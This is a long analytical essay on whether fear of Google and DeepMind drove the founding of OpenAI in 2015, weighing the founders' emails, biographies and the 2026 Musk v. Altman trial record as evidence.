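# Fear of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI in 2015

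## What is the claim, and what evidence can test it?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015 and promised to develop artificial intelligence for the good of humanity. They hoped eventually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Nobody was close to that in 2015, but Google looked closer than any other company because in 2014 it had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose declared goal was AGI.

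According to a common account, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a few others founded OpenAI in a hurry because they feared that Google and DeepMind would control AGI, and in doing so they started the very race they had feared. Here, a race means competition in which each developer speeds up or spends less on safety because it fears that another will build AGI first. Two laboratories working on the same problem are not enough to make a race in this sense.

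The account has a pleasing irony, which is one reason to be careful with it.

### The people and the dates

Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he gave the laboratory $38 million in its early years. Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, ran Y Combinator (YC), a startup investor that was to house and partly fund the new laboratory. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had recently left his job as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher on neural networks, left Google to direct the laboratory's research.

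Demis Hassabis and Larry Page were on the other side. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer, had co-founded DeepMind and led it. Page, Google's co-founder, had quarrelled with Musk about the dangers of AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind. |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman emails Musk to propose an AI laboratory at YC. Musk replies two hours later: "Probably worth a conversation". |
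| 24 June 2015 | Altman sends a plan: seven to ten researchers to start with, a governing board of five, and a foundation that owns the technology. |
| Summer and autumn 2015 | The founders court researchers and donors. |
| 20 November 2015 | Altman describes a Delaware nonprofit with the working name YC AI. Musk wants it independent of YC and doubts the legal form. |
| 22 November 2015 | Brockman writes to Musk about the launch. Musk answers that $100 million is too small a sum to announce and that he will help to raise it to $1 billion. |
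| 11 December 2015 | The founders announce OpenAI. |

OpenAI was announced 200 days after Altman's first email. Three weeks before the announcement, Musk and Altman had still not agreed on what kind of legal entity to create.

### Four claims in one

The common account makes four claims, and each of them needs its own evidence:

1. Alarm about Google and DeepMind led the founders to start a laboratory.
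2. Alarm made them do it hastily.
3. Haste made their choices worse.
4. The founding started a race.

Private messages from before the founders had committed themselves would support the claim that fear of DeepMind led to the decision, if the writers gave Google as a reason and then acted on it, for example by raising the budget when DeepMind made progress. Evidence against the claim would be a plan for a laboratory that predates the worry, or founders giving quite different reasons to people who did not care about Google. Altman and Musk may also have started an AI laboratory anyway. Both men liked very large projects, and the fear may have been a justification for one they already wanted to start.

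The 200 days alone are weak evidence of haste, since startups form in weeks and university institutes take years. Stronger evidence would be some sign that the founders skipped a step they would normally have taken, such as a written agreement about who controlled what, because DeepMind was moving ahead. If the deadline came from somewhere else, for instance from a researcher who had to answer another job offer, then the founders did hurry, but alarm was not the direct cause.

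The claim that haste did harm is probably the hardest to establish, because it requires a choice that turned out badly and some reason to think that more time would have produced a better one. The legal form is the obvious candidate for a rushed mistake, since the founders were still arguing about it in late November and OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019. But in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. If the founders did not know this in 2015, another six months of discussion might not have revealed it. OpenAI has a motive to give that date, because a discovery in 2017 makes the later change look innocent. A February 2016 email in the same post is better evidence. In it, Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of machines mattered less than ideas from top people.

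The claim about a race requires that other laboratories moved faster, or cut back on safety, because they feared OpenAI, not just that they grew after 2015. Internal messages in which Google staff gave OpenAI as the reason for a bigger budget or an earlier release would strongly support it. Growth that was already under way, or that followed from better hardware, would count against it. We would also need to compare what happened with what would probably have happened had nobody founded OpenAI, which no document can record. The court papers help least here because Musk sued OpenAI and Microsoft, not Google, so the published letters come overwhelmingly from people on one side of the supposed race. They are still evidence of how OpenAI behaved. In February 2016, Musk wrote to Sutskever that the chance of a DeepMind breakthrough rose every year, and that he wanted "a high sense of urgency" in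 the company. He wrote as if OpenAI were in a race, but this was two months after its announcement, so the letter is better evidence about what OpenAI did next than about why it began.

Some of the four claims could be true and others false. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole account only about 41% (0.8⁴). The last claim could be true even if the middle two are false, because a slow founding with excellent lawyers could also have started a race.

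### How the founders' emails became public

Until 2024, outsiders knew the story mainly from interviews and the founders' own accounts. The emails became public because of a dispute between the founders. Musk resigned as OpenAI's co-chair in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Fortune (2025) reports that he sued for breach of contract early in 2024, over what he called the betrayal of OpenAI's nonprofit aims. That March, OpenAI responded with a blog post reproducing some of its correspondence with him, including the November 2015 exchange about how much money to announce.

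Musk then filed a federal case, which Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* dates to 5 August 2024. His filings that November revealed a much longer series of emails, starting with Altman's of 25 May 2015. OpenAI published its second selection on 13 December 2024. The trial, held in Oakland in April and May 2026, added texts and other documents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions hundreds of pieces of evidence.

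### What the court decided

In his lawsuit, Musk said that Altman and Brockman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, broken that promise and enriched themselves. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said in January that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk at the founding that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit company. Nobody asked the jury to decide why Altman and Musk had wanted a laboratory. Musk's November 2024 complaint had contained 26 claims, but Fortune (2026) reported on the eve of trial that he had dropped the fraud claims and that only two claims would go forward, for breach of charitable trust and for unjust enrichment.

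On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that the law gave him three years to bring the charitable-trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. Musk said he had understood only in 2023 how far OpenAI had moved from its nonprofit origins. OpenAI said he should have known long before, because he had been so close to its early workings. Schrager, who covered the trial for the *Daily Journal*, notes that the judge had twice treated the disagreement as a dispute of fact and left it to the jury.

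The jurors had to stop filling in their form once they had answered yes on lateness. They therefore never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, points out. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and adopted it in a written order two days later. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes her as saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. Musk complained that "the judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits of the case", and he was right on that narrow point. The closest a judge came to a view of the merits was in March 2025, when Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her order, which called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed.

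Musk said immediately that he would appeal, but he had not filed a notice of appeal by 10 August 2026, according to Mondaq's account of the docket, the latest available. The obstacle is that part of the lawsuit is still pending, and a party normally cannot appeal until the trial court has finished the whole case. On 19 May Musk's side asked for a separate final judgment on the finished part, which federal procedure allows if the court sees no just reason for delay, but the court had not entered one by 10 August. Headlines in July about an appeal by xAI concern a different case, over trade secrets, which Blumberg describes in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*.

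Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims of harassment remain in the main case. The judge appointed a mediator on 1 July to try to settle all of it, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. None of this depends on what anyone feared in 2015. Even if Musk wins an appeal, the parties will go back to arguing about a promise, so historians should not wait for a court to decide the question of motive.

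### How far to trust the record

OpenAI and Musk's lawyers each chose what to publish for their own reasons. OpenAI's December 2024 post states its argument in its title. Its timeline opens in November 2015, with Musk questioning the nonprofit, and omits the previous six months, including Altman's first email, which mentioned Google. OpenAI also blacked out passages. In its copy of Musk's February 2016 email, one comes directly before his remarks on DeepMind's chances and another ends the message. The hidden text may or may not be important.

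Musk suggested a conversation on 25 May, and Altman's detailed plan came a month later. No transcript exists of what they said in between, or of the dinners and calls at which the founders recruited their researchers. So the absence of DeepMind from a given month's emails is weak evidence that the founders weren't thinking about it.

The witnesses who filled these gaps had a lot at stake. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, and he owned a competitor. Altman and Brockman were defending their jobs at OpenAI, which was valued at $852 billion and planned to go public. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document", and the judge remarked that the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe.

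An email from 2015 usually deserves more weight than testimony from 2026, because its writer was not yet a party to a lawsuit, did not know how things would turn out, and had not spent a decade telling the story. The weight of a statement depends on how much likelier a person is to make it if it is true than if it is false. If fear of Google drove Musk, he would almost certainly say so in court. But he would very probably say so even if it had not, because it supports his accusation that others stole a charity. Suppose the two chances are 95% and 90%. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely before hearing him should think it about 51% likely afterward. Now suppose a founder made an offhand private remark in 2015 that he had a 60% chance of making if the fear was real and a 20% chance of making if it was not. That remark should raise the 50% to 75%. The percentages are invented, but the contrast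 holds whenever Musk would have made the courtroom statement either way.

Documents from 2015 are usually better evidence than later testimony, but not always. In May 2015 Altman wanted Musk's backing, and Musk's worries about AI were already public, so Altman had a reason to bring up Google whether or not it worried him. Messages are better evidence when the writer did not need to win over the recipient, or when he admitted something awkward. Testimony given in 2026 may be as strong as a document when a witness concedes a point that hurts his own case, or when Musk and Altman agree about an event of 2015 despite disagreeing about nearly everything since. Testimony and later interviews are the only evidence for the dinners and phone calls.

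## Why were Musk and Altman alarmed about Google by 2015?

By most accounts, Demis Hassabis was the first person to make Musk afraid of AI. They met in 2012 at a conference run by the investor Peter Thiel's fund, which had backed both DeepMind and SpaceX, and Hassabis arranged to tour Musk's rocket factory. Over lunch in the canteen, Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars so that people would survive a catastrophe on Earth. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, adapted from his biography of Musk, writes that Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of catastrophes, and that Musk thought about this in silence for almost a minute. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, give a sharper version, in which Hassabis said Mars would work as a refuge as long as superintelligent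 machines did not follow people there.

### Musk, Hassabis and Page

Musk soon put $5 million into DeepMind. Isaacson says he wanted to monitor the company, while Metz and colleagues say he wanted to be closer to the creation of the technology. Musk normally refused to invest in companies he did not run, and the drawback here was that his stake gave him no say in who would own DeepMind.

DeepMind had never hidden its aim of building AGI. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis on a stage beside San Francisco Bay in August 2010, saying he would talk about ways to build AGI and faltering before he said the term.

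A few weeks after the lunch, Musk told Larry Page about DeepMind. The two had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often slept at Page's house in Palo Alto. *Book review*, an assessment of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, says Musk bragged to Page about his investment and possibly helped prompt Google's purchase. Metz and colleagues say Page saw a demonstration of DeepMind's software playing Atari games and wanted to get involved, which could also be true.

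Musk is the main source for his late-night conversations with Page in Palo Alto. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) cites his 2023 interview with the television host Tucker Carlson, in which Musk said he used to raise AI safety with Page and felt that Page did not take it seriously enough. By then Musk had fallen out with OpenAI and had a motive to make its founding look noble. But Thier also cites Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, published in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. Vance wrote that Musk feared Page might naively be working on an evil AI that could end mankind, so Musk's worry about Page in particular predates OpenAI.

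At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google was planning to buy DeepMind. He and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the sale. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis from an upstairs closet. According to Isaacson, Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Google announced the purchase a few weeks later, in January 2014.

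Hassabis chose Google for reasons unrelated to Musk's fears. He had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent. Then Google paid $44 million for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students in an auction that DeepMind had quickly left, and Hassabis decided he had to sell. According to Mallaby's reviewer, he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, whereas Musk might not have been able to raise the money without Thiel's support.

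The failed bid is good evidence that, well over a year before Altman wrote to him, Musk objected to Page controlling AI. It does not show that he would have minded controlling it himself. Mallaby writes that Musk stayed bitter and wanted nobody to build AI if he could not. Musk also began calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on. Mint reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury at the trial that Musk "never cared about AI safety" and cared only about being on top.

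Savitt's claim is hard to reconcile with what Musk did between the sale and the founding. He told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". *Book excerpt* (Hao, 2025), from *Empire of AI*, describes a young researcher, Timnit Gebru, asking him why this worried him more than climate change. He replied that climate change would not kill everyone. He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to distribute to researchers working on such risks, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). In May 2015, he met President Obama alone and suggested regulation, but came away thinking that Obama had understood and would not act.

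None of this gave Musk a laboratory, and he kept expressing his worry about Hassabis in private for years, which suggests that it was sincere. In a December 2018 message, one of the exhibits listed by Internal Tech Emails, he wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in Hassabis's hands. He had left OpenAI's board ten months earlier.

### When did Page call Musk a "speciesist"?

In court, Musk told a much simpler story. On 28 April 2026, he testified that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The word, usually spelled "speciesist", means someone who favours their own species as a racist favours their own race. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and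 Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk called this insane, and Page then called him a speciesist. Musk then considered what the opposite of Google would be and decided it was an open-source nonprofit.

If Musk is right, Page must have insulted him before Musk agreed to start a laboratory. Musk's biographer and the New York Times date the insult two years apart.

Isaacson places the quarrel between Musk and Page at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Musk argued that without safeguards, machines might make people irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Hao gives the same year and a shorter version of the exchange.

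Metz and colleagues place the argument between Musk and Page at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015, a three-day event that his wife, Talulah Riley, had organised at a country resort in Napa Valley. On the first night, the two men sat down by a fire pit after dinner, and as the argument grew heated, some of the more than 30 guests gathered to listen. The reporters interviewed two people who attended, and they quote Musk as saying later that Page's insult was "the last straw".

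Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* gives a third date. It quotes a Wall Street Journal essay that mentions a 2017 conversation, recalled in the book *Life 3.0*, in which Page defended digital life. The physicist Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0* in 2017, so the essayist may have confused the year of the book with that of the conversation. By 2017, OpenAI was already more than a year old.

July 2015 looks like a better supported date for the conversation than 2013. Hao may have taken her date from Isaacson, whose biography appeared two years before her book, which would make them one source. The Times had two guests as sources and placed the conversation at Musk's 44th birthday party, which is harder to misdate than "a party in 2013." Musk was born in June 1971, so he did turn 44 that summer. Roytburg reports that Musk also dated the conversation to 2015 under oath, although he seems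 to have described it as a meeting rather than a party.

Isaacson's chronology is doubtful elsewhere too. He says that Musk attended the only meeting of a safety council that Page had agreed to set up, thought it worthless, and therefore began hosting dinners about AI and went to see Obama in May 2015. But Metz and colleagues date the council's first meeting to 14 August 2015. If they are right, the meeting came after Musk saw Obama, and Isaacson may have misdated the party as well.

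The evidence from the friendship is less clear. In 2014, Page said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, which would be a strange remark about someone he had broken with the year before. But Isaacson does not claim that the party ended the friendship. Musk told Isaacson that Page stopped seeing him after Musk recruited Sutskever from Google. Fortune still listed the pair among the business world's surprising best friends in 2016, but that was after both possible dates, so it doesn't help choose between them. And because the two men argued about AI so often, Page may have used the word more than once. Odds of about two to one in favour of July 2015 seem reasonable.

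If the quarrel happened in July 2015, it cannot have been why Musk agreed to a laboratory, because Altman had proposed one on 25 May and Musk had replied "Agree on all" to a detailed plan on 24 June. The insult might still have made him more determined. A few weeks after the party, according to the Times, he dined with Altman and several researchers, and by November he was arguing for a far larger budget than the one proposed. If the quarrel happened in 2013, it came early enough to be the reason, but Musk still had no laboratory when Altman wrote to him well over a year later.

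In 2023, Musk told Carlson that OpenAI existed because he used to stay at Page's house and talk to him late into the night about AI safety. This account is easier to believe because it fits Vance's biography and doesn't depend on the date of a party.

### How Altman came to worry

Altman's fear seems to have come from reading and from talking to people who studied the subject. He explained it in a two-part blog post. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported on the second part on 6 March, eleven weeks before he first emailed Musk about a laboratory.

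In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a capable enough machine might wipe us out without any ill will, much as we wash bacteria off our hands. Programmers usually give a learning program something to maximise, and as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory Altman had learned that programs often maximise it in ways nobody predicted. Most goals are also easier to reach with more resources, and people are using many of those resources.

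Altman also thought that progress might look slow and then "go vertical". Researchers call this a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. But he acknowledged that the change might instead be so gradual that people would barely notice it.

Much of this resembles the argument of *Superintelligence*, an unlikely 2014 bestseller by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Bostrom argues that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier threat, including nuclear weapons, and that people must manage its development carefully.

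In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the American government and all others to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He wanted a new agency to watch for groups that were training such systems, and he wanted companies to show it periodically what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, and a human might have to approve each step by which a program improved itself. He also wanted the first superhuman system to have rules against harming humanity, although he admitted that nobody knew how to write them. He said regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first such system would matter a great deal.

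He did not say who the bad guys were, and neither post mentions Google or DeepMind by name. Altman came closest when he marvelled at software that could beat people at unfamiliar video games by looking at the screen and using the controls, which sounds very like DeepMind's Atari program. He also thought superhuman AI was "probably still decades away".

By 25 May, however, Altman was telling Musk that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first. His own reasoning could have led him to this view. If the first system matters most and nobody can stop its development, the next question is who will build it, and Google was the obvious candidate.

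Hao reports that Musk later said in a lawsuit that Altman had mirrored everything Musk had ever said about AI to win his trust. Altman's posts make it hard to believe that his general fear of AI was feigned. He published them under his own name before he proposed the laboratory, and he thanked several people with their own interest in the danger for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded its rival Anthropic. Still, Altman often called Musk a childhood hero, so some of his worry may have come from Musk.

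The charge that Altman mirrored Musk's views is more plausible for his views on Google. In the emails released so far, Altman first singles out the company in a message to Musk, whose backing he wanted.

Altman had not given up on regulation, and he and Musk had also been discussing a letter about it. On 24 June, Altman suggested holding the letter back until the laboratory was under way, then releasing it with a message saying that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk's name off, and he suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk agreed to the plan that evening.

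Starting a laboratory before pressing for rules made some sense. The head of a laboratory who asks for rules that would bind his own staff is more persuasive than an investor writing on his blog, and Musk had just concluded that Obama would do nothing. But until they had a competitor of their own, the two men were putting off rules that might have slowed everyone down. Fear that Google was about to win would explain that choice, but so would simply wanting a laboratory.

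### Was Google as dangerous as they thought?

Google was rich and well staffed. Metz and colleagues say it offered $650 million for DeepMind, while Thier gives the price as $500 million. In August 2015, the charity evaluator GiveWell reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which both worked on the dangers of AI, each had an annual budget of about $1 million. The higher price for DeepMind was about 325 times their combined annual budget.

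Musk told Carlson that before OpenAI, DeepMind had controlled about three-quarters of all AI talent. That figure is surely too high. Microsoft and Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had bid against Google for Hinton's group, and Facebook had tried to buy DeepMind. Many good researchers were still at universities.

DeepMind's published work was impressive but narrow. Its best-known result by late 2015 was a program that taught itself to play simple Atari video games and became better than people at several of them. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* cites it as a sign that algorithms were becoming more versatile, since DeepMind did not have to design a new program for each task. But Atari games are simple environments with explicit scores, which most jobs lack. A reviewer in The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* says DeepMind had done nothing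 of note by the time Google bought it. That seems harsh, since the Atari demonstration was enough to make Page want the company.

DeepMind stunned other researchers after OpenAI's founding, when its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in March 2016. Most experts had thought this was another ten years away. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, but DeepMind did not announce it until January 2016. The founders were right that DeepMind was further ahead than its publications suggested, although in the summer of 2015 they could only have been guessing. But AlphaGo could play only Go, and nothing DeepMind had published gave Altman a reason to shorten his estimate of decades.

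Page's attitude is harder to judge because the accounts of it come from Musk and others who heard Page talk. Gold, Delouya and Maruf, in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, asked Google for comment on Musk's testimony but reported no reply. In the Times account, Page predicted that people would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete, with the best winning. The essay quoted by Slashdot says he argued that digital life is a desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Musk's testimony is the only one of these accounts in which Page says it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans.

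Most of what Page reportedly said is defensible. If a machine could be conscious, it is not obvious that its experiences should count for less than ours because it is made of silicon, and someone could believe that and still want to prevent a massacre. But Page ran the company that owned DeepMind, and someone who expects machines to succeed us and rather likes the idea has less reason to spend money on preventing it. Musk had grounds to worry about that even if Page never said the worst thing Musk attributes to him.

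Hassabis and his co-founders would sell only if the buyer agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to put its AGI technology under an independent board of technologists and ethicists. Google agreed. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* described Hassabis's work on the board, which might not be independent if it sat inside Google.

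The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after Google announced the purchase. Musk, who was a member, hosted the meeting in a conference room beside his office at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also attended. Isaacson says that the board never met again and that Musk thought it was basically a sham.

Musk had a point, because the board met only once and so could provide little oversight. But he was not neutral, because he had agreed to Altman's plan 51 days earlier and was listening to DeepMind's plans while helping to start a competitor. Hoffman later joined OpenAI's board. According to Mallaby, Hassabis was angry because he had invited both men in good faith and they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

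It is unclear why the board never met again. Google may never have taken it seriously, which would fit the long delay before the first meeting. Hassabis and Page may also have seen no sense in sharing more plans with people who were backing a competitor, in which case the founding of OpenAI helped to end the oversight that Musk complained was worthless.

Hassabis also objected on principle. Mallaby says Hassabis hoped to gather the best scientists on one team at a secluded site, a little like the Manhattan Project, to concentrate on building a safe superintelligence. A single team could slow down when something looked dangerous because it would have no close rival. Musk and Altman reached the opposite conclusion over dinner in Palo Alto. Isaacson reports that they thought many competing systems, each a check on the others, would be safer than a few controlled by big corporations.

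Much of this disagreement is about trust. Hassabis's plan appealed to anyone who trusted the team in charge, but he had sold DeepMind to Google, so they had to trust Page as well. The founders' alternative required less trust in any one person, but it would work only if the competing systems were roughly equal in strength and none could do irreparable harm before the others stopped it.

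## Do the founding emails show that fear of Google drove the decision?

The founding emails are strong evidence that fear of Google drove Musk's decision, weak evidence for Altman's, and hardly any evidence for Brockman's or Sutskever's. Even Musk's best statement of the fear dates from November 2015, five months after he agreed to help start a laboratory, so it explains why he committed so fully to the project better than why he first agreed to it.

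### Altman's argument

In his first email to Musk, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and guessed that many of the top 50 or so people would work on it. A nonprofit could make the technology belong to the world, while the staff would earn startup-like pay if the project succeeded. He added that they would obviously support all regulation.

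Here is the argument with its steps separated:

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AI.
2. So somebody will develop it.
3. It would be better if someone other than Google did so first.
4. YC could hire enough of the best researchers to have a real chance of being first.
5. So YC should start a laboratory.

The first step in Altman's argument does not distinguish between preventing AI forever and delaying it. Prevention would take a permanent worldwide ban, and he was probably right that nobody would manage that. Delay is much easier, and he evidently believed that people could change the pace, because eleven weeks earlier he had asked governments for rules that would slow some developers and speed up others. Even if AI was certain to come, a new laboratory could affect when it came and how carefully its builders worked.

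"It will happen anyway" answers the objection that building AI causes a disaster people would otherwise have escaped, but it is not a reason to build AI. The case for a laboratory depends on the third and fourth steps.

Altman gave no reason for the third claim, that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AGI first. He didn't write what Google would do with AGI or why that would be bad, and Musk probably didn't need the explanation. "Someone other than Google" also includes Facebook, Baidu and the world's militaries, and Altman presumably didn't want any of them to build it first. He needed to show that the proposed laboratory would be a better first builder than Google. The main difference he offered was that a nonprofit would make the technology belong to the world, but that would not make the technology itself safer.

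His argument also depends on an unstated premise, that adding a competitor would not increase the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the new laboratory Google is certain to be first, with a 20% chance of disaster. The new laboratory would be more careful, with a 10% chance of disaster, and it has a one in four chance of beating Google. Founding it then cuts the risk from 20% to 17.5%. But if competition makes both laboratories hurry, and this adds three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total becomes 20.5%, which is higher than if the new laboratory had never been founded. In general, a laboratory like this reduces the risk only if its chance of winning, multiplied by how much safer it is than Google, exceeds the danger that competition adds.

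Musk's idea of a counterweight, a second strong laboratory alongside Google, avoids part of this problem. A counterweight could do some good without finishing first if competition made Google behave better, but competition might also make Google behave worse. Altman and Musk don't discuss which was more likely in any email released so far.

Anyone who distrusts a competitor could make the same argument. Hassabis could have replaced "Google" with "Altman and Musk" in the email and concluded that DeepMind should go faster.

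### The plan of 24 June

A month later Altman sent Musk five numbered points, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The mission would be to build "the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it seemed the safest. He meant, roughly, that many people would have powerful AI, instead of one company or government having all of it. He added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

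The goal of building AGI first conflicts with the goal of distributing it. Whoever builds the first AGI has, at least for a while, the monopoly that worried Musk, and everyone else has to trust the owner to give it away. Altman's answer was a foundation run by five people, including himself and Musk. That would be an improvement on Google only if those five were more trustworthy than Page and Hassabis, or if they could restrain one another.

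Altman did not mention Google or DeepMind in the plan. Musk did not mention them either, replying "Probably worth a conversation" in May and accepting the plan in June with "Agree on all." To learn why he agreed, we have to rely on his earlier actions, above all his attempt to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and on what he wrote later.

### What else could they have done?

In the released emails, Altman and Musk discuss only one way to keep Google from building AGI badly. If they had mainly been afraid of that, we would expect them to have compared several.

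Altman and Musk could have worked for regulation alone. Altman had publicly asked for it, but with Musk's agreement he put off their letter about it until the laboratory was under way. Musk's disappointment with Obama was a fair reason to doubt that politicians would act soon, but a weaker reason to start building AI themselves.

The founders could have encouraged careful researchers to join DeepMind. Google had the money, the computers and many of the best people, so ten cautious recruits might have achieved more inside it than outside. But they would also have made DeepMind stronger, and Page would still have made the final decisions. Someone who objected to Google owning DeepMind, as Musk did, would have seen little point in encouraging this.

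The founders could have pressed Google from inside. Musk was unusually well placed to do so because he sat on the outside board that was supposed to oversee DeepMind's AGI work. But he agreed to Altman's plan for a competitor before that board had met, and so before he had tried to use its oversight.

Finally, they could have paid other people to work on safety. In October, Altman was suggesting a starting commitment of $100 million, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The two best-known institutes working on the dangers of AI each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so $100 million would have funded both for 50 years. It is unclear whether the institutes could have used the money well or influenced Google at all.

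Altman and Musk may have discussed every alternative by phone, but Altman already had an answer in mind when he wrote to Musk in May. Only the first two of the email's six sentences concern whether anyone could prevent AI, and by the fifth he was estimating how many researchers would join.

### "Freemind" and the "neutral group"

Musk's clearest early complaint about DeepMind came while the founders were choosing a name. The Verge describes an exchange from November 2015 in which he proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind". He liked that the name suggested digital intelligence freely available to everyone, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The exchange probably dates from around 22 November, because Musk began by praising a "great call" with Brockman, and Brockman wrote to him that day after a phone call.

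The reference is to J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, in which one magic ring gives its owner power over the others. The heroes destroy it because they decide nobody can be trusted with it, whereas Musk proposed giving everybody such a ring.

His description of DeepMind was also slightly unfair. Hassabis hoped that a single team would build AGI, but he had made Google promise that an independent board would control it. Under that plan, the team that built AGI would not rule with it, though someone who thought the board would be useless, as Musk soon did, might not see much difference.

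Musk then promised to give the laboratory whatever time was useful, even if that left less for SpaceX and Tesla, and to admit publicly that he was involved, which he expected to shock many people. He thought AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human survival, and he wrote that "action should follow belief". These promises are better evidence of his motives than his courtroom testimony, because Altman already wanted a laboratory and didn't need to be frightened into one, and because Musk wrote before DeepMind had announced its victory at Go. But Musk said that the threat of AI, not Google, justified his time. His fear of AI might have led him to give money to safety researchers or to campaign for a law, but his dislike of DeepMind's approach explains why he backed a rival laboratory.

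Musk seemed less sure of "Freemind" when he wrote to Brockman on 23 November, in a thread that Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces. He was going back and forth on it and also liked "Freeman", which reminded him of the scientist hero of the video game *Half-Life* and of the founders' aim, "maximum freedom of action for humanity". He did not mention DeepMind. Brockman and Altman had come up with Axon, AI Summer and Difference Engine. Musk thought Axon sounded too much like Exxon, so Brockman offered Cogito, Latin for "I think", because it had an individualistic feel. By 3 December Musk was suggesting the Open AI Institute. "Freemind" was the only one of these names proposed with a complaint about a competitor.

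Brockman seems to have wanted a different tone. When he sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement on 22 November, he said he hoped they would enter the field "as a neutral group" that collaborated widely. A laboratory that existed to stop Google would not be neutral, whatever it published. Brockman wanted people to talk about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", which implies at least a mild objection to Google winning. But he added that neutrality was the best way to become a leading research institution, so he was also thinking about how to get established.

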